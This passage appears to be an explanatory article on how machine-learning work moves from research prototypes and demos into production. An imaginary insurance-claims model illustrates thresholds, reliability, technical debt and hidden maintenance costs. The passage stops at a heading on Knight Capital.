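# Why machine-learning work mixes research, demonstrations and production, and what that costs in reliability

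## Research prototypes, demonstrations and production systems

Machine learning is a way of making software in which an algorithm works out a function, called a model, from examples instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. Models sort spam, transcribe speech, flag fraud and run chatbots. The people who build them work partly as researchers, trying out ideas that may well fail, and partly as engineers, keeping a service running for customers. Research and engineering call for different code and tests, yet the same files often pass from one to the other almost unchanged.

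A *research prototype* is code and a model that someone builds to find out whether an idea works, and its author runs it and watches the output. A *demonstration* shows a system on inputs or in conditions that the presenters have chosen. A *production system* runs without its author watching, and other people or programs depend on it. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 13 practitioners about moving models into production, counts only software that serves end users as production. The wider definition is more useful, because a model that feeds a nightly internal report can also do damage when it fails and nobody notices.

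Research prototypes, demonstrations and production systems differ most in what counts as success. A researcher builds a prototype to answer a question, for perhaps three colleagues, and a negative answer is still useful if it took little time or money to get. A demonstration succeeds if it convinces its audience, usually a manager, a customer or an investor. A production system has to keep working next month, on inputs nobody picked, for people who did not build it. Some releases fall in between, such as the "research preview", which a company opens to the public while describing it as experimental.

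Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, turned these differences into a scale of ten levels, modelled on NASA's scale for spacecraft. At Level 1 they want "quick and dirty" code, reviewed by fellow researchers, and they discourage full test coverage. At Level 4 the team demonstrates the technology on real data, often to product managers who are seeing it for the first time. Level 5 is the handover from researchers to product engineers, which Lavin and colleagues say organisations commonly skip. At Level 6 engineers rewrite the code to precise specifications with comprehensive tests, because users will now depend on it. They also consider a system only as ready as its least ready part, so a polished website around a hastily written model is still at the model's level.

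*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) merges that scale with two others and ranks work mainly by whether its evidence comes from a laboratory, a realistic trial or daily operation. Under its rules, a launched system that nobody monitors counts as "qualified" but not as "proven", the top level.

Rough code is still a sensible choice in a prototype. Teams abandon or repurpose many prototypes, and as Shome and colleagues point out, tidying one early is worthwhile only if its author already knows that it will ship, and in what form. One of their interviewees wrote modular code from the start and found the later move to production easier, but the effort would have been wasted if the team had abandoned the project. The programmer Simon Willison takes a similar view of code that a language model writes from prompts. He considers it useful for proving an idea but unfit for production unless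 a developer understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

### Building a model, step by step

Practitioners have no single agreed description of the process. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025), a literature survey, uses five stages: defining the problem, collecting and preparing data, exploring the data, building and evaluating the model, and deploying and maintaining it. Suppose, for example, that a health insurer wants a model to decide which claims it can pay without a human check. The insurer and its figures are imaginary, but one of the practitioners whom Shome and colleagues interviewed described a system that approves claims automatically.

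The insurer starts with old claims. Each record holds the policy level, the amount, the diagnosis and the claims handler's decision. That decision is the *label*, the answer the model should reproduce. The handler may have been wrong, and nothing later in the process corrects the error.

In *training*, an algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model, its *weights*, until the outputs match the labels well enough. In a simple model each weight fixes how far one feature of the claim, such as the amount, pushes the result up or down. With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the model computes

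score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

which always falls between 0 and 1. A high score means that the claim resembles those that handlers paid.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them and then be useless on a new claim, so developers keep some data back. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes a split into training data, validation data that developers can use to compare settings as often as they like, and test data that they ideally use only once, at the end. This final measurement is called the *held-out test*, and its usual result is *accuracy*, the share of cases the model gets right.

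Suppose the insurer holds out 10,000 claims, of which handlers paid 8,000 and refused 2,000. Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which the insurer pays a claim automatically. Every other claim goes to a handler. The model is right when a claim that handlers paid scores above the threshold, or when one that they refused does not.

| Rule | Claims paid automatically | Paid, though handlers had refused | Accuracy |
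| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay everything | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% |
| Pay if the score is above 0.5 | 8,100 | 300 | 95% |
| Pay if the score is above 0.9 | 6,000 | 60 | 78.8% |

The cautious threshold is less accurate than having no model. The insurer should probably still prefer it, because it cuts wrong payments from 300 to 60, though it gives handlers more work. Kästner makes the same point with cancer screening, where a model that always predicts "no cancer" is highly accurate but finds nobody who is ill.

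*Deployment* means connecting the model to the software that receives claims and sends out payments. According to *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026), a report on the control system of a particle accelerator, preparing a model for use is often the hardest phase, because the people who understand the model and the people who understand the machine have to work closely together. *Monitoring* follows deployment and means watching the model's decisions and checking for *drift*, a change over time in the data it receives. The interviewee with the claims system had an alert that went off when the system approved fewer claims than usual, a possible sign of fraud.

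Accuracy is harder to monitor because handlers don't see the claims that the system pays automatically, so nobody finds out whether a handler would have refused them. The insurer can check by sending a random sample of high-scoring claims to handlers anyway. Another practitioner in the study by Shome and colleagues did something similar, setting aside the web traffic that no model had affected and retraining on it.

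### What a learned model lacks

A developer of ordinary software can test a function against a written statement of what it should do. In Kästner's example, the description of a function that computes tax deductions cites the relevant part of the tax code and limits the permitted inputs, so a programmer who has never seen the rest of the system can write the function and another can check it. A function that transcribes an audio file can be described in one line, but no document specifies which transcripts are correct or how many errors are too many.

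Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish two kinds of specification. A *statement specification* describes what a task should accomplish, and a *solution specification* describes how to check a result. The equation x³ − x = 0 provides both, since anyone can substitute −1, 0 or 1 and see that it holds, whereas the instruction "Pay the claims that deserve paying" provides neither. Software testers call a source of correct answers an *oracle*, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) treats the lack of a dependable one as a central difficulty in testing machine-learning components. The insurer's only oracle is its handlers, who may disagree about the same claim.

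This contrast is easy to overstate. Kästner notes that complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and that engineers have long coped with vague ones by talking to each other and testing heavily. *Developing AI Products Part 3*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes a workable substitute for the drawings that product managers give programmers: a list of the conditions in which the product must work and the performance it must reach in each. The insurer could write "outpatient claims under €500, at most one wrong payment in 100". A target like this concerns averages, though, so a single bad payment does not show that the model has broken its specification.

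The insurer can also put ordinary rules around the model, such as sending every claim above €2,000 to a handler, and programmers can test these rules like any other code. Kästner borrows the example of a smart toaster in which a model picks the toasting time and plain code caps it. The model will sometimes burn the toast, but the cap prevents a fire.

### From notebook to demo to live service

An analyst at the insurer begins in a *computational notebook*, such as Jupyter, where code runs in separate cells and the results appear beneath each one. All the practitioners in the study by Shome and colleagues started their prototypes this way. The analyst loads a file of past claims, notices that one claim in fifty has no diagnosis code, and adds a line of code that deletes those rows. A chart looks odd, so the analyst repairs a column and runs the cell again. The model then scores 95% on the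 held-out test. These steps are reasonable in a prototype, and deleting the rows does no harm because no customer is waiting on a two-year-old record.

Six weeks later the analyst shows the model to managers. A small web page takes a claim and returns "pay" or "check", and the analyst has picked a dozen claims to show what the model can do, including two awkward ones. The analyst puts the 95% figure on a slide but leaves out the 0.5 threshold behind it, the deleted rows, and the fact that the test claims came from the same two years and the same claim form as the training data. The analyst would happily explain all this, but the managers do not know what to ask.

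Once the project is approved, an engineer copies the notebook cells into a script that runs every night. The script keeps the line that deletes incomplete rows, which had only removed some untidy history in the notebook. In the live service, that line removes customers, whose claims then reach neither the payment system nor a handler, and no error message appears. The script also keeps the threshold of 0.5, simply because it was in the code, and the assumption that tomorrow's claims will look like the old ones, which holds until a hospital group changes its billing format. The analyst, who would have spotted the odd chart, is not involved in the nightly run.

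Kästner gives a similar example of an imaginary start-up that sells transcription based on excellent academic results. Its customers' recordings are noisier than the benchmark audio, some files sit in a queue for days, nobody dares to update a key library for almost a year, and the team doesn't know how well the model is performing unless a customer complains.

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the later work that a shortcut makes necessary, which grows the longer it is put off. Other authors have catalogued such debts for machine learning. Shome and colleagues add "oversight debt", the checking that a person did by eye in the notebook and that engineers must build as software once that person has gone.

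### Accuracy and reliability, trust and trustworthiness

Accuracy measures how often the insurer's model is right on average, under the conditions of the test. *Reliability* is whether a system behaves consistently, withstands changed conditions, fails predictably and keeps its failures bounded. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew these four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to *agents*, systems in which a language model takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The properties also apply fairly well to the claims model. It should give the same claim the same answer on different days, and a new date format should not change that answer. Handlers should be willing to pay about 80 of every 100 claims that score 0.8. A mistake should cost the insurer hundreds of euros at worst.

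Models with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose a model is right on 90% of claims and goes wrong only on bills from foreign hospitals. The insurer can send those bills to handlers and automate the rest. If the same number of errors could fall on any claim, the insurer can't tell which payments to check. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. The insurer has dropped the human check, so its model has to meet the stricter standard for working alone.

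A model needs a separate measure of reliability unless it is right on every claim under every condition. A held-out test normally covers only conditions like those in the training data, and Kästner warns that accuracy in production is often much lower than developers measured beforehand.

Users show *trust* in a system when they act on its results without checking them. *Trustworthiness* is how much of that trust the system's record justifies. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reports a talk in which Karpathy, an AI researcher, recalled riding in a Waymo self-driving prototype in 2014. The car needed no intervention, and he thought that self-driving had arrived, although a great deal of work remained. He described the difference between a demonstration and a product as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In programming, any() is true if at least one case succeeds,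 and all() is true only if every case does.

The insurer's managers are in the same position as the passenger. A model that is right on 95% of claims would get a dozen randomly drawn claims all right 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), and the analyst did not draw at random. At the same accuracy, a live service with 1,000 claims a day makes about 50 mistakes a day, 30 of them wrong payments. Karpathy's works.all() is too strict a standard for a learned model, which will always make some errors. A production team can reasonably aim to know how many errors to expect and how much they can cost.

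Users can also misjudge how far to trust a system after launch. At the threshold of 0.9, handlers see the 4,000 claims that the model held back, of which 2,060 are payable. They never see the 60 wrong payments, so the model looks too cautious to them, and they may well ask for a lower threshold. Rabanser and colleagues add that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that when a system's stated confidence does not match its record, people either rely on it too much or defer needlessly.

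There are several kinds of evidence on what happens when research, demonstrations and production are mixed. Experienced engineers' arguments explain mechanisms but give no frequencies. Interviews and surveys show what practitioners do and why, but a sample of 13 people in Europe, recruited through the interviewers' own networks and social media, doesn't represent the profession. Counts from code repositories do give frequencies, but only for code that researchers can access. Experiments isolate causes under artificial conditions, and a public demo shows that something worked at least once. Companies' postmortems, their written accounts of what caused a failure and what they changed, describe real breakdowns in detail, but only those the companies chose to write up. Field studies, such as those of medical models in hospitals, come closest to measuring how these systems affect the people they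 are used on.

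## Explanations for why machine-learning work stays rough

The insurer's analyst left the notebook rough because nobody knew yet whether a model could sort claims at all. That reason is sound, but it no longer applies once the company has decided to depend on the model. There are three further explanations for why the code often stays rough after that. Engineers can't rebuild a trained model from a design as they can ordinary software, practitioners have little theory for working out which parts of a recipe matter, and the people who would have to tidy the code get little credit for it.

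### Uncertainty about what will survive

Teams drop many prototypes, so cleaning up code early is often wasted effort. According to Modern Descartes' *A Research Codebase Manifesto*, research code also changes far faster than product code, and the usual engineering advice doesn't always suit it. A product can keep earning money after its code stops changing, but research code that stops changing has failed, because its purpose is to try out new ideas.

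Suppose that tidying a prototype at the start takes c days and tidying it later takes k times as long, because by then other code relies on it and its author has forgotten the details. The prototype survives with probability p. A team that tidies early spends c days whatever happens. A team that waits spends kc days only if the prototype survives, which comes to pkc days on average. Early tidying is cheaper only when

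c < pkc, or p > 1/k.

With c = 10 days and k = 4, tidying later takes 40 days, so tidying now saves time on average only if the notebook's chance of survival is above 25%. The analyst put that chance at 10%. Waiting would therefore take 4 days of tidying on average, compared with 10 days for tidying now, so leaving the notebook alone was the right decision.

Then the managers liked the demo, and the project's chance of survival rose to 80%. The analyst would now gladly spend the original 10 days on cleanup, but the work has grown to 40 days. Waiting would take 32 days on average, because the project may still be cancelled. The same calculation that justified the rough notebook therefore favours leaving it rough until the launch is certain.

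This leaves out the harm that a rough version does while it runs. The insurer's nightly script loses one claim in fifty, or 20 a day. If each lost claim costs the insurer €30 in complaints and late handling, the loss is €600 a day, roughly the cost of a day of an engineer's time. If nobody notices for 60 days, the harm H equals about 60 days of engineering work. Launching the rough version and tidying it afterwards then costs p(kc + H) on average, and the break-even chance falls to c/(kc + H) = 10/100, or 10%.

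| Chance of survival | Tidy at the start | Tidy later, no harm meanwhile | Launch rough, tidy after 60 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 days | 4 days | 10 days |
| 25% | 10 days | 10 days | 25 days |
| 80% | 10 days | 32 days | 80 days |

After the demo, tidying the work before launch takes 40 days, while launching the rough version leads to an average of 80 days of work. It therefore makes sense to tidy between approval and launch, when researchers hand the work to engineers.

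Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, dispute the premise that most of the work is abandoned. They argue that scientists typically work in a similar direction for years, and that each project builds on the one before. A prototype with a 10% chance of shipping may contain a data-loading routine that is reused in every later project, so p is close to 1 for that routine.

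Some tidying also takes so little time that a project's chance of survival hardly matters. Listing the versions of the libraries that a project uses takes one command, and without the list somebody later has to guess them. If the command takes a minute and the guessing takes a working day, k is 480, and making the list is worthwhile at any chance of survival above about 0.2%. Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined 1,008 code repositories linked from papers at the 2024 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. About 90% contained Python code, but only 39% had either of the two standard files for such a list. Roughly a quarter had packaging files, which can do the same job, so the true gap is smaller, but uncertainty about survival can't explain the rest of it.

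Uncertainty does explain why people put off larger jobs, such as splitting a notebook into tested modules, and Wolter and Veeramacheneni acknowledge that skipping tests probably saves time in small, short projects. Early tidying also saves less time than k suggests, because much of the later work goes into what Shome and colleagues call oversight debt, which a clean notebook does not reduce. If 25 of the 40 later days go into that, early tidying saves only 15 days and is worthwhile only when p exceeds 10/15, about 67%. Coding agents that shorten late repair raise this threshold further.

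### The experiment becomes the product

A programmer who builds a rough booking system to see what customers want can throw it away afterwards, because the team can write down what it learned and somebody else can build the real system from that description. The insurer's analyst has no such description. The experiment produced a set of weights, and putting the result into service means using those weights and the exact steps that prepared the data for them. Similarly, a company that builds on someone else's language model carries over the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model.

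Cleaning up these parts changes what the system does. Suppose the notebook entered 0 wherever a patient's age was missing, and training gave age a weight of −0.02 per year. An engineer then replaces the zeros with the average age, 45. In the insurer's scoring formula this lowers the sum by 0.9, so a claim with a missing age that used to score 0.92 now scores 0.82. Under the cautious threshold of 0.9, it goes to a handler instead of straight to payment. The average is a more reasonable value than 0, but the weights were fitted to data containing the zeros, so correcting the mistake properly means training and testing the model again.

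Companies that make large language models also put experiments into production. In *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023), Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager for ChatGPT, describes researchers training the models and a product group building on top of them. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for just over a year, says most ideas for the models start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger training run (quoted in Willison, 2025).

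Teams do sometimes rebuild prototypes for production. One practitioner whom Shome and colleagues interviewed had to rewrite a prototype from an academic paper because it used TensorFlow, a library for neural networks, and the company's production software used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The rewrite kept the idea but produced a different model. Even with the same accuracy, the new model could fail on different cases, so it needed testing like any new experiment.

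Rebuilding is also practical only when a model is easy to retrain. An insurer can retrain a small claims model in minutes, while a company that rents access to a large language model can't retrain it from scratch. The explanation therefore fits language models much better than small models of tabular data. It also doesn't justify the line of code that deletes incomplete claims, because an engineer could have sent those claims to a handler without changing the model's weights.

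### Practice ahead of theory

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the "test of time" award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly.

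If nobody knows why a training recipe works, nobody can simplify it with confidence. A filtering step that runs twice may be an accident or the reason the model does well. The way to find out is to remove the repeat and train again, so people under time pressure leave it in.

Rahimi and Recht described a more specific version of the problem in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), published the week after the speech. Practitioners adjust a model's architecture until one of the usual training algorithms can fit it. Switching to an algorithm that reaches a lower training error in less time can then produce worse test results, because the designers chose the model to suit the old algorithm. The model and its training algorithm look like separate components in the code, so an engineer would expect to replace one without disturbing the other.

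Rahimi and Recht also corrected one of their own examples. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, has a setting β₂ that is normally 0.999, and at step t it divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ. A change in a rounding procedure turned 0.999 into 1, so Adam divided by zero. They conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but stood by two other cases in which adding up the same numbers in a different order had led training to a drastically different solution.

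Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejected the comparison as insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he listed inventions that came before their theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only once they have practical importance. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years even though they worked.

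Rahimi and Recht wrote that by rigour they meant better experiments more than mathematics, in particular controlled experiments that explain an effect, and that they did not want to slow down invention. LeCun's historical examples, such as the steam engine, are a good argument against requiring theory to come first, but not against experiments that change one thing at a time.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that developers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They also argue that a theory is emerging, and some of it already reduces the need for trials. Scaling laws predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow, so a laboratory can estimate the result of an expensive run beforehand. Other results let developers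 choose settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

Production teams need to know when an input differs too much from the training data. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that no robust general method exists for deciding this. He also observes that medicine manages with incomplete theory and isn't called alchemy, and he argues that testing and monitoring take the place of understanding in AI. If he is right, incomplete understanding may justify using a strange recipe, but it makes testing more necessary, so it can't explain why a team left the tests out.

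Recht (2025) has since praised the field's methods in *metascience of pull requests*, crediting its success to open data, code that others can rerun, and competitive testing. He adds that even people who adapt a model with downloadable weights can learn only so much, because they don't know what its training data contained. Trial and error works best when outsiders can repeat the trials, which commercial models increasingly make impossible.

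### What earns credit

Researchers need papers, and conferences set deadlines. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, that papers often failed to identify which of several changes had produced a gain. Wolter and Veeramacheneni describe a similar problem with code, where competing groups can publish first by skipping tests, packaging and lists of libraries. They oppose this because the time saved is lost when members leave and newcomers must reproduce the old results without help. That is true for the group, but a doctoral student who will be gone by then has little reason to care.

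Requests from conferences don't seem to change much. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) asks authors to supply a licence and a list of libraries. Yet in 2024 its share of repositories with library lists was no higher than at ICML or ICLR, two other large conferences that accept similar work, and its share with a licence was the lowest of the three. Wolter and Veeramacheneni's file counts are a crude measure and reflect the repositories as they stood in 2025, but neither weakness obviously favours one conference.

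Authors also face little risk after publication. According to *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025), the conferences have no robust process for correcting errors in the papers they publish. A researcher whose untidy evaluation code produced a wrong number will probably never be held accountable for it.

Researchers are also rewarded for doing well on benchmarks, the shared tests they use to compare models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes competition for higher rankings on these tests as the main way the field has advanced. Statisticians advise locking test data away, but practitioners did the opposite. A ranking records only the score, not the state of the code that produced it.

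The best evidence on whether rough code matters comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. In *On the Relation between Code Quality and Machine Learning Performance*, Mignard, Costiou and Etien (2026) ran two automatic checkers over 265,363 competition notebooks, one for general faults in Python code and one for 34 data-science rules, such as making results that depend on random numbers repeatable. They then compared the faults in each team's best notebook per competition (45,443 notebooks in all) with its final score on hidden data. General faults had almost no relation to the score. Notebooks that broke more of the data-science rules scored slightly worse, among experts and beginners alike, though this correlation can't establish the cause.

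Competitors can therefore ignore general tidiness without ranking lower, and other users' votes don't reward it either. Competitors with strong records broke fewer of the data-science rules but made slightly more general coding errors than other people. They seem to have learned only the habits that go with a good score.

Mignard and colleagues conclude that people should adopt good engineering practice from the start because it does not reduce performance. However, they did not measure how many hours it takes, and competitors are short of time.

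The same data are evidence against blaming deadlines. About 51,000 of the notebooks were submitted after their competition had closed, and they had almost the same density of faults as the 214,000 submitted before. Habit may explain the similarity, since Kaggle users often start from a copy of somebody else's notebook. A contest that lasts weeks or months also puts less pressure on people than the last night before a conference submission.

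*Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the recent progress of AI to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, which is a strong argument for rankings. A field that competes on public tests has to make at least some of its work repeatable, which many tidier disciplines don't have to do. But competition improves only what the test measures, and benchmarks rarely measure whether a stranger can maintain the code or whether the model fails safely.

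### Research and product in one team

Companies can change these rewards by deciding who works with whom. Traditionally, researchers hand a finished idea to engineers, who turn it into a product. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) explains why Google mostly avoided this. A single team would typically explore an idea, write the software, maintain it and help run the service. It usually wrote "production, or near-production, code from day one" and rarely built an elaborate prototype, because that would delay the launch. Google Translate came out of a research group that went on to operate it.

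The advantages are that researchers see actual users and data, and that nothing gets lost in a handover. Google's teams also had powerful shared infrastructure, which reduced the effort of writing decent code early (c in the break-even calculation). The people who decided whether to put in that effort were also responsible for the later work, kc, so they had good reason to take it seriously.

OpenAI joined research and product for similar reasons. Morikawa told Gergely that the company did not want researchers to throw models "over the wall" to engineers. Many requests that look like product questions, such as how to make answers shorter, turn out to be research questions, so the ChatGPT team included researchers who ran their own tests on users. He said that many prototypes "very quickly found their way to prod" (production), and that OpenAI shipped features quickly because researchers and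 engineers worked so closely. In the passage that Willison quotes, French-Owen describes the resulting code as a mix of libraries by Google veterans, designed for large scale, and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from a doctorate, with nobody enforcing a common style across the company.

Joining the teams can thus bring engineering standards into research earlier or let research code into production. Which happens probably depends on what the company demands before launch. Both accounts come from insiders with a reason to be proud, and neither gives failure rates. The risks Spector and colleagues admit are to research, since teams close to a product may miss new developments and prefer small improvements. Commercial rivalry adds pressure to ship. In the year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced something new almost every month, but that pace doesn't show how much checking the company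 left out.

### What is particular to machine learning

Anyone who writes code to find something out, including physicists, economists and start-up founders, faces uncertainty about whether the code will last and credit that goes to the wrong work. By ordinary standards of tidiness, machine-learning code is not clearly worse than other code. Mignard and colleagues summarise two relevant studies. Jebnoun and colleagues found no significant difference in ten common design faults between 59 deep-learning systems and 59 conventional ones. Siddik and Bezemer examined about 247,000 Kaggle notebooks and found those without machine learning only slightly cleaner.

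The notebook format may not be the cause either. Grotov and colleagues found more faults in notebooks than in plain scripts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but Adams and colleagues found more in scripts on Kaggle.

Other fields share machine learning's weakness of theory only in part, and machine learning is even more unusual in that an experiment's weights become the product. Learned models are also harder to test. Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out that training takes a long time and that its results vary from run to run. They suggest testing the code that prepares the data, since the code that trains the network usually comes from large, well-tested libraries. At the insurer, a test that counted claims before and after the clean-up step would have caught the missing diagnosis codes on the first night, and it would have taken a few minutes to write.

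## Arguments that machine-learning systems are costly to maintain

The best-known argument about the cost of machine learning is that teams can build and launch a system quickly and cheaply, but maintaining it is difficult and expensive because of problems that remain even when the code is tidy. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, a group of engineers at Google, first made this argument in a 2014 workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*. A longer version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues), followed in 2015.

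"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) borrows the idea of technical debt from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992. The paper accepts that some debt is worth taking on but warns about debt that nobody notices. It argues that a machine-learning system has all the maintenance problems of ordinary software and several more, which mostly arise between components, where tests of single functions don't catch them.

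### Entanglement

A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change to one of them can alter the effect of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose the insurer's model gives the amount of a claim a weight of −0.4 per €1,000. Part of that weight reflects the hospital rather than the amount, because a few hospitals with careless billing also send the largest bills. When the team adds each hospital's past refusal rate as a feature and retrains the model, the weight on the amount shrinks to −0.1. For a €5,000 claim from a hospital with careless billing, the amount used to lower the sum in the scoring formula by 2.0. Now it lowers the sum by 0.5, and the refusal rate lowers it by another 2.0.

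One night the file of refusal rates fails to arrive, and the script enters 0 for every hospital. The sum for that claim is now 1.5 higher than before anyone added the feature. If nothing else has changed, a claim that originally scored 0.70 now scores 0.91 and passes even the cautious threshold of 0.9, so losing the feature has left the insurer worse off than if it had never added it.

The same applies to training settings and to the choice of data. One remedy is to train several models and combine their results, but Sculley and colleagues warn that the combined models are still entangled, so improving one can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors coincide with those of the others. They also suggest tracking predictions separately for each slice of the data, which at the insurer could mean each hospital group.

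Teams can also entangle whole models. If the insurer wants to score dental claims, the quick way is to train a small second model that corrects the existing model's score. Later improvements to the first model may then make the dental scores worse. If teams stack several such corrections, they may be unable to improve any single model without harming the whole system.

### A threshold in another team's program

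The dental model's builders at least know that they depend on the claims model. Sculley and colleagues define "undeclared consumers" as people or programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing.

Suppose the claims team makes its model available on the company network without requiring users to register. The travel-insurance team, which also receives medical bills, sends the model 1,000 bills a day and pays any that score above 0.9. It picked that threshold from the claims team's test, in which 6,000 of 10,000 claims scored above 0.9 and 60 of those were wrong payments. Assume that travel bills behave like the test claims.

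An analyst on the claims team then finds that two-fifths of the refused claims in the training file are duplicates, scattered evenly. The analyst deletes them and retrains. In a formula like the insurer's, this barely changes the weights but raises the constant b by about ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51, which multiplies every claim's odds of payment, score / (1 − score), by about 5/3. A claim that scored 0.844 had odds of 5.4 and now has odds of 9 and a score of 0.9.

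The ranking of the claims has not changed, so when the claims team moves its own threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, its service pays exactly the same claims as before. But suppose that 700 of the test claims had old scores between 0.844 and 0.9, and that handlers had refused 60 of them.

| Per 10,000 claims | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims team: threshold | 0.5 | 0.625 |
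| Claims team: paid automatically | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Travel team: threshold | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Travel team: paid automatically | 6,000 | 6,700 |
| Travel team: wrong payments | 60 | 120 |

The travel team now makes about 12 wrong payments a day instead of 6, although nobody changed its program and the claims team only corrected a mistake. Sculley and colleagues warn that correcting a faulty signal can disrupt systems that have adapted to it, as with the corrected ages in the insurer's notebook.

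They recommend restricting access to a model's output, so that its owners know who uses it, and having software choose new thresholds on held-out data after each retraining. They also recommend an alarm that goes off when a system's actions exceed a set limit. Such an alarm would have been enough here. Chance alone moves the travel team's daily share of approvals by about 1.5 percentage points, so a jump from 60% to 67% would stand out on the first day.

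### Data that other people control

Programmers have tools that list which pieces of code depend on which others. Sculley and colleagues found far fewer such tools for data, and they think data dependencies can be as costly as code dependencies and harder to detect. The insurer's model, for example, receives diagnosis codes through a table that another department maintains. If that department merges two categories to simplify its reports, the scores change. The insurer can freeze its own copy of the table and adopt a new version only after testing it, but the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain both versions.

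Some inputs add risk for almost no benefit. After a merger, for example, a model might receive both the old and the new code for each policy, and training might spread the weight across the two. If somebody later stops filling in the old codes because no other program needs them, the model's predictions could get worse. To find such inputs, Sculley and colleagues suggest regularly removing one at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls.

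A model can also affect its own future training data. At the threshold of 0.5, the insurer wrongly pays 300 of every 10,000 claims. If those go into next year's training file labelled "paid", the next model will learn to pay similar claims. Sending a random sample of claims to handlers whatever the model predicts, as described earlier, limits this effect.

Feedback loops that run through the outside world are harder to find. Suppose hospitals buy billing software that favours whichever wording gets paid fastest. The insurer's model and the billing software would then adapt to each other without either company knowing. Sculley and colleagues give a similar example of two investment firms whose trading models react to each other's bids.

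### The code around the model

Sculley and colleagues estimate that in a mature system the machine learning may be at most 5% of the code. Much of the rest is what they call *glue code*, which gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. The insurer's package accepts only a table of numbers, so engineers write code that turns claim forms into such tables and scores into payments. This code works only with that package, so trying a better one means rewriting most of it. They recommend putting a common interface in front of every package, so that changing a package affects only the code behind the interface.

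When glue code for preparing data grows piece by piece, it becomes a *pipeline jungle*. The insurer's nightly script at first only reads claims and deletes incomplete rows. Someone adds a step for one hospital group's format, then another to join in the refusal rates, then an intermediate file that a third script reads. After a year, nobody can test one step without running them all. Sculley and colleagues see little remedy other than redesigning the whole pipeline. They partly blame the separation of researchers from engineers, and recommend the mixed teams that Spector and colleagues described at Google.

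Mixed teams can create a different problem, because people who can edit the live code will run experiments in it. They can easily add a branch that runs only when a switch is on. If the insurer's team tries regional price limits for a week and leaves the branch in place, nothing bad happens at first. But ten such switches allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Colyer (2016), who summarised the workshop paper in a blog post of the same title, quotes the paper's account of a cleanup at Google that removed tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code from one important system.

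*Configuration*, the settings that determine what a system does, also accumulates problems. The insurer's file might exclude claims from one week in March because a scanner misread the amounts, switch off a feature that slows the service, and set three thresholds. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet Sculley and colleagues observed that both researchers and engineers treated configuration as an afterthought. They recommend that teams review every change to the settings as they would review code, and use software to detect unused settings.

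Sculley and colleagues list a "prototype smell", using the programmers' word for a sign of a deeper problem. In their view, a research prototype that survives beside a production system often means the production system is poor. If the insurer's team tests every idea in the analyst's old notebook because changing the live pipeline takes three weeks, the pipeline is probably too brittle, and tidying the notebook would not fix that. The notebook also needs upkeep, its results on a small sample rarely hold at full scale, and somebody under time pressure may put it into service. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats that last step as a separate debt, "prototype debt".

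### Knight Capital

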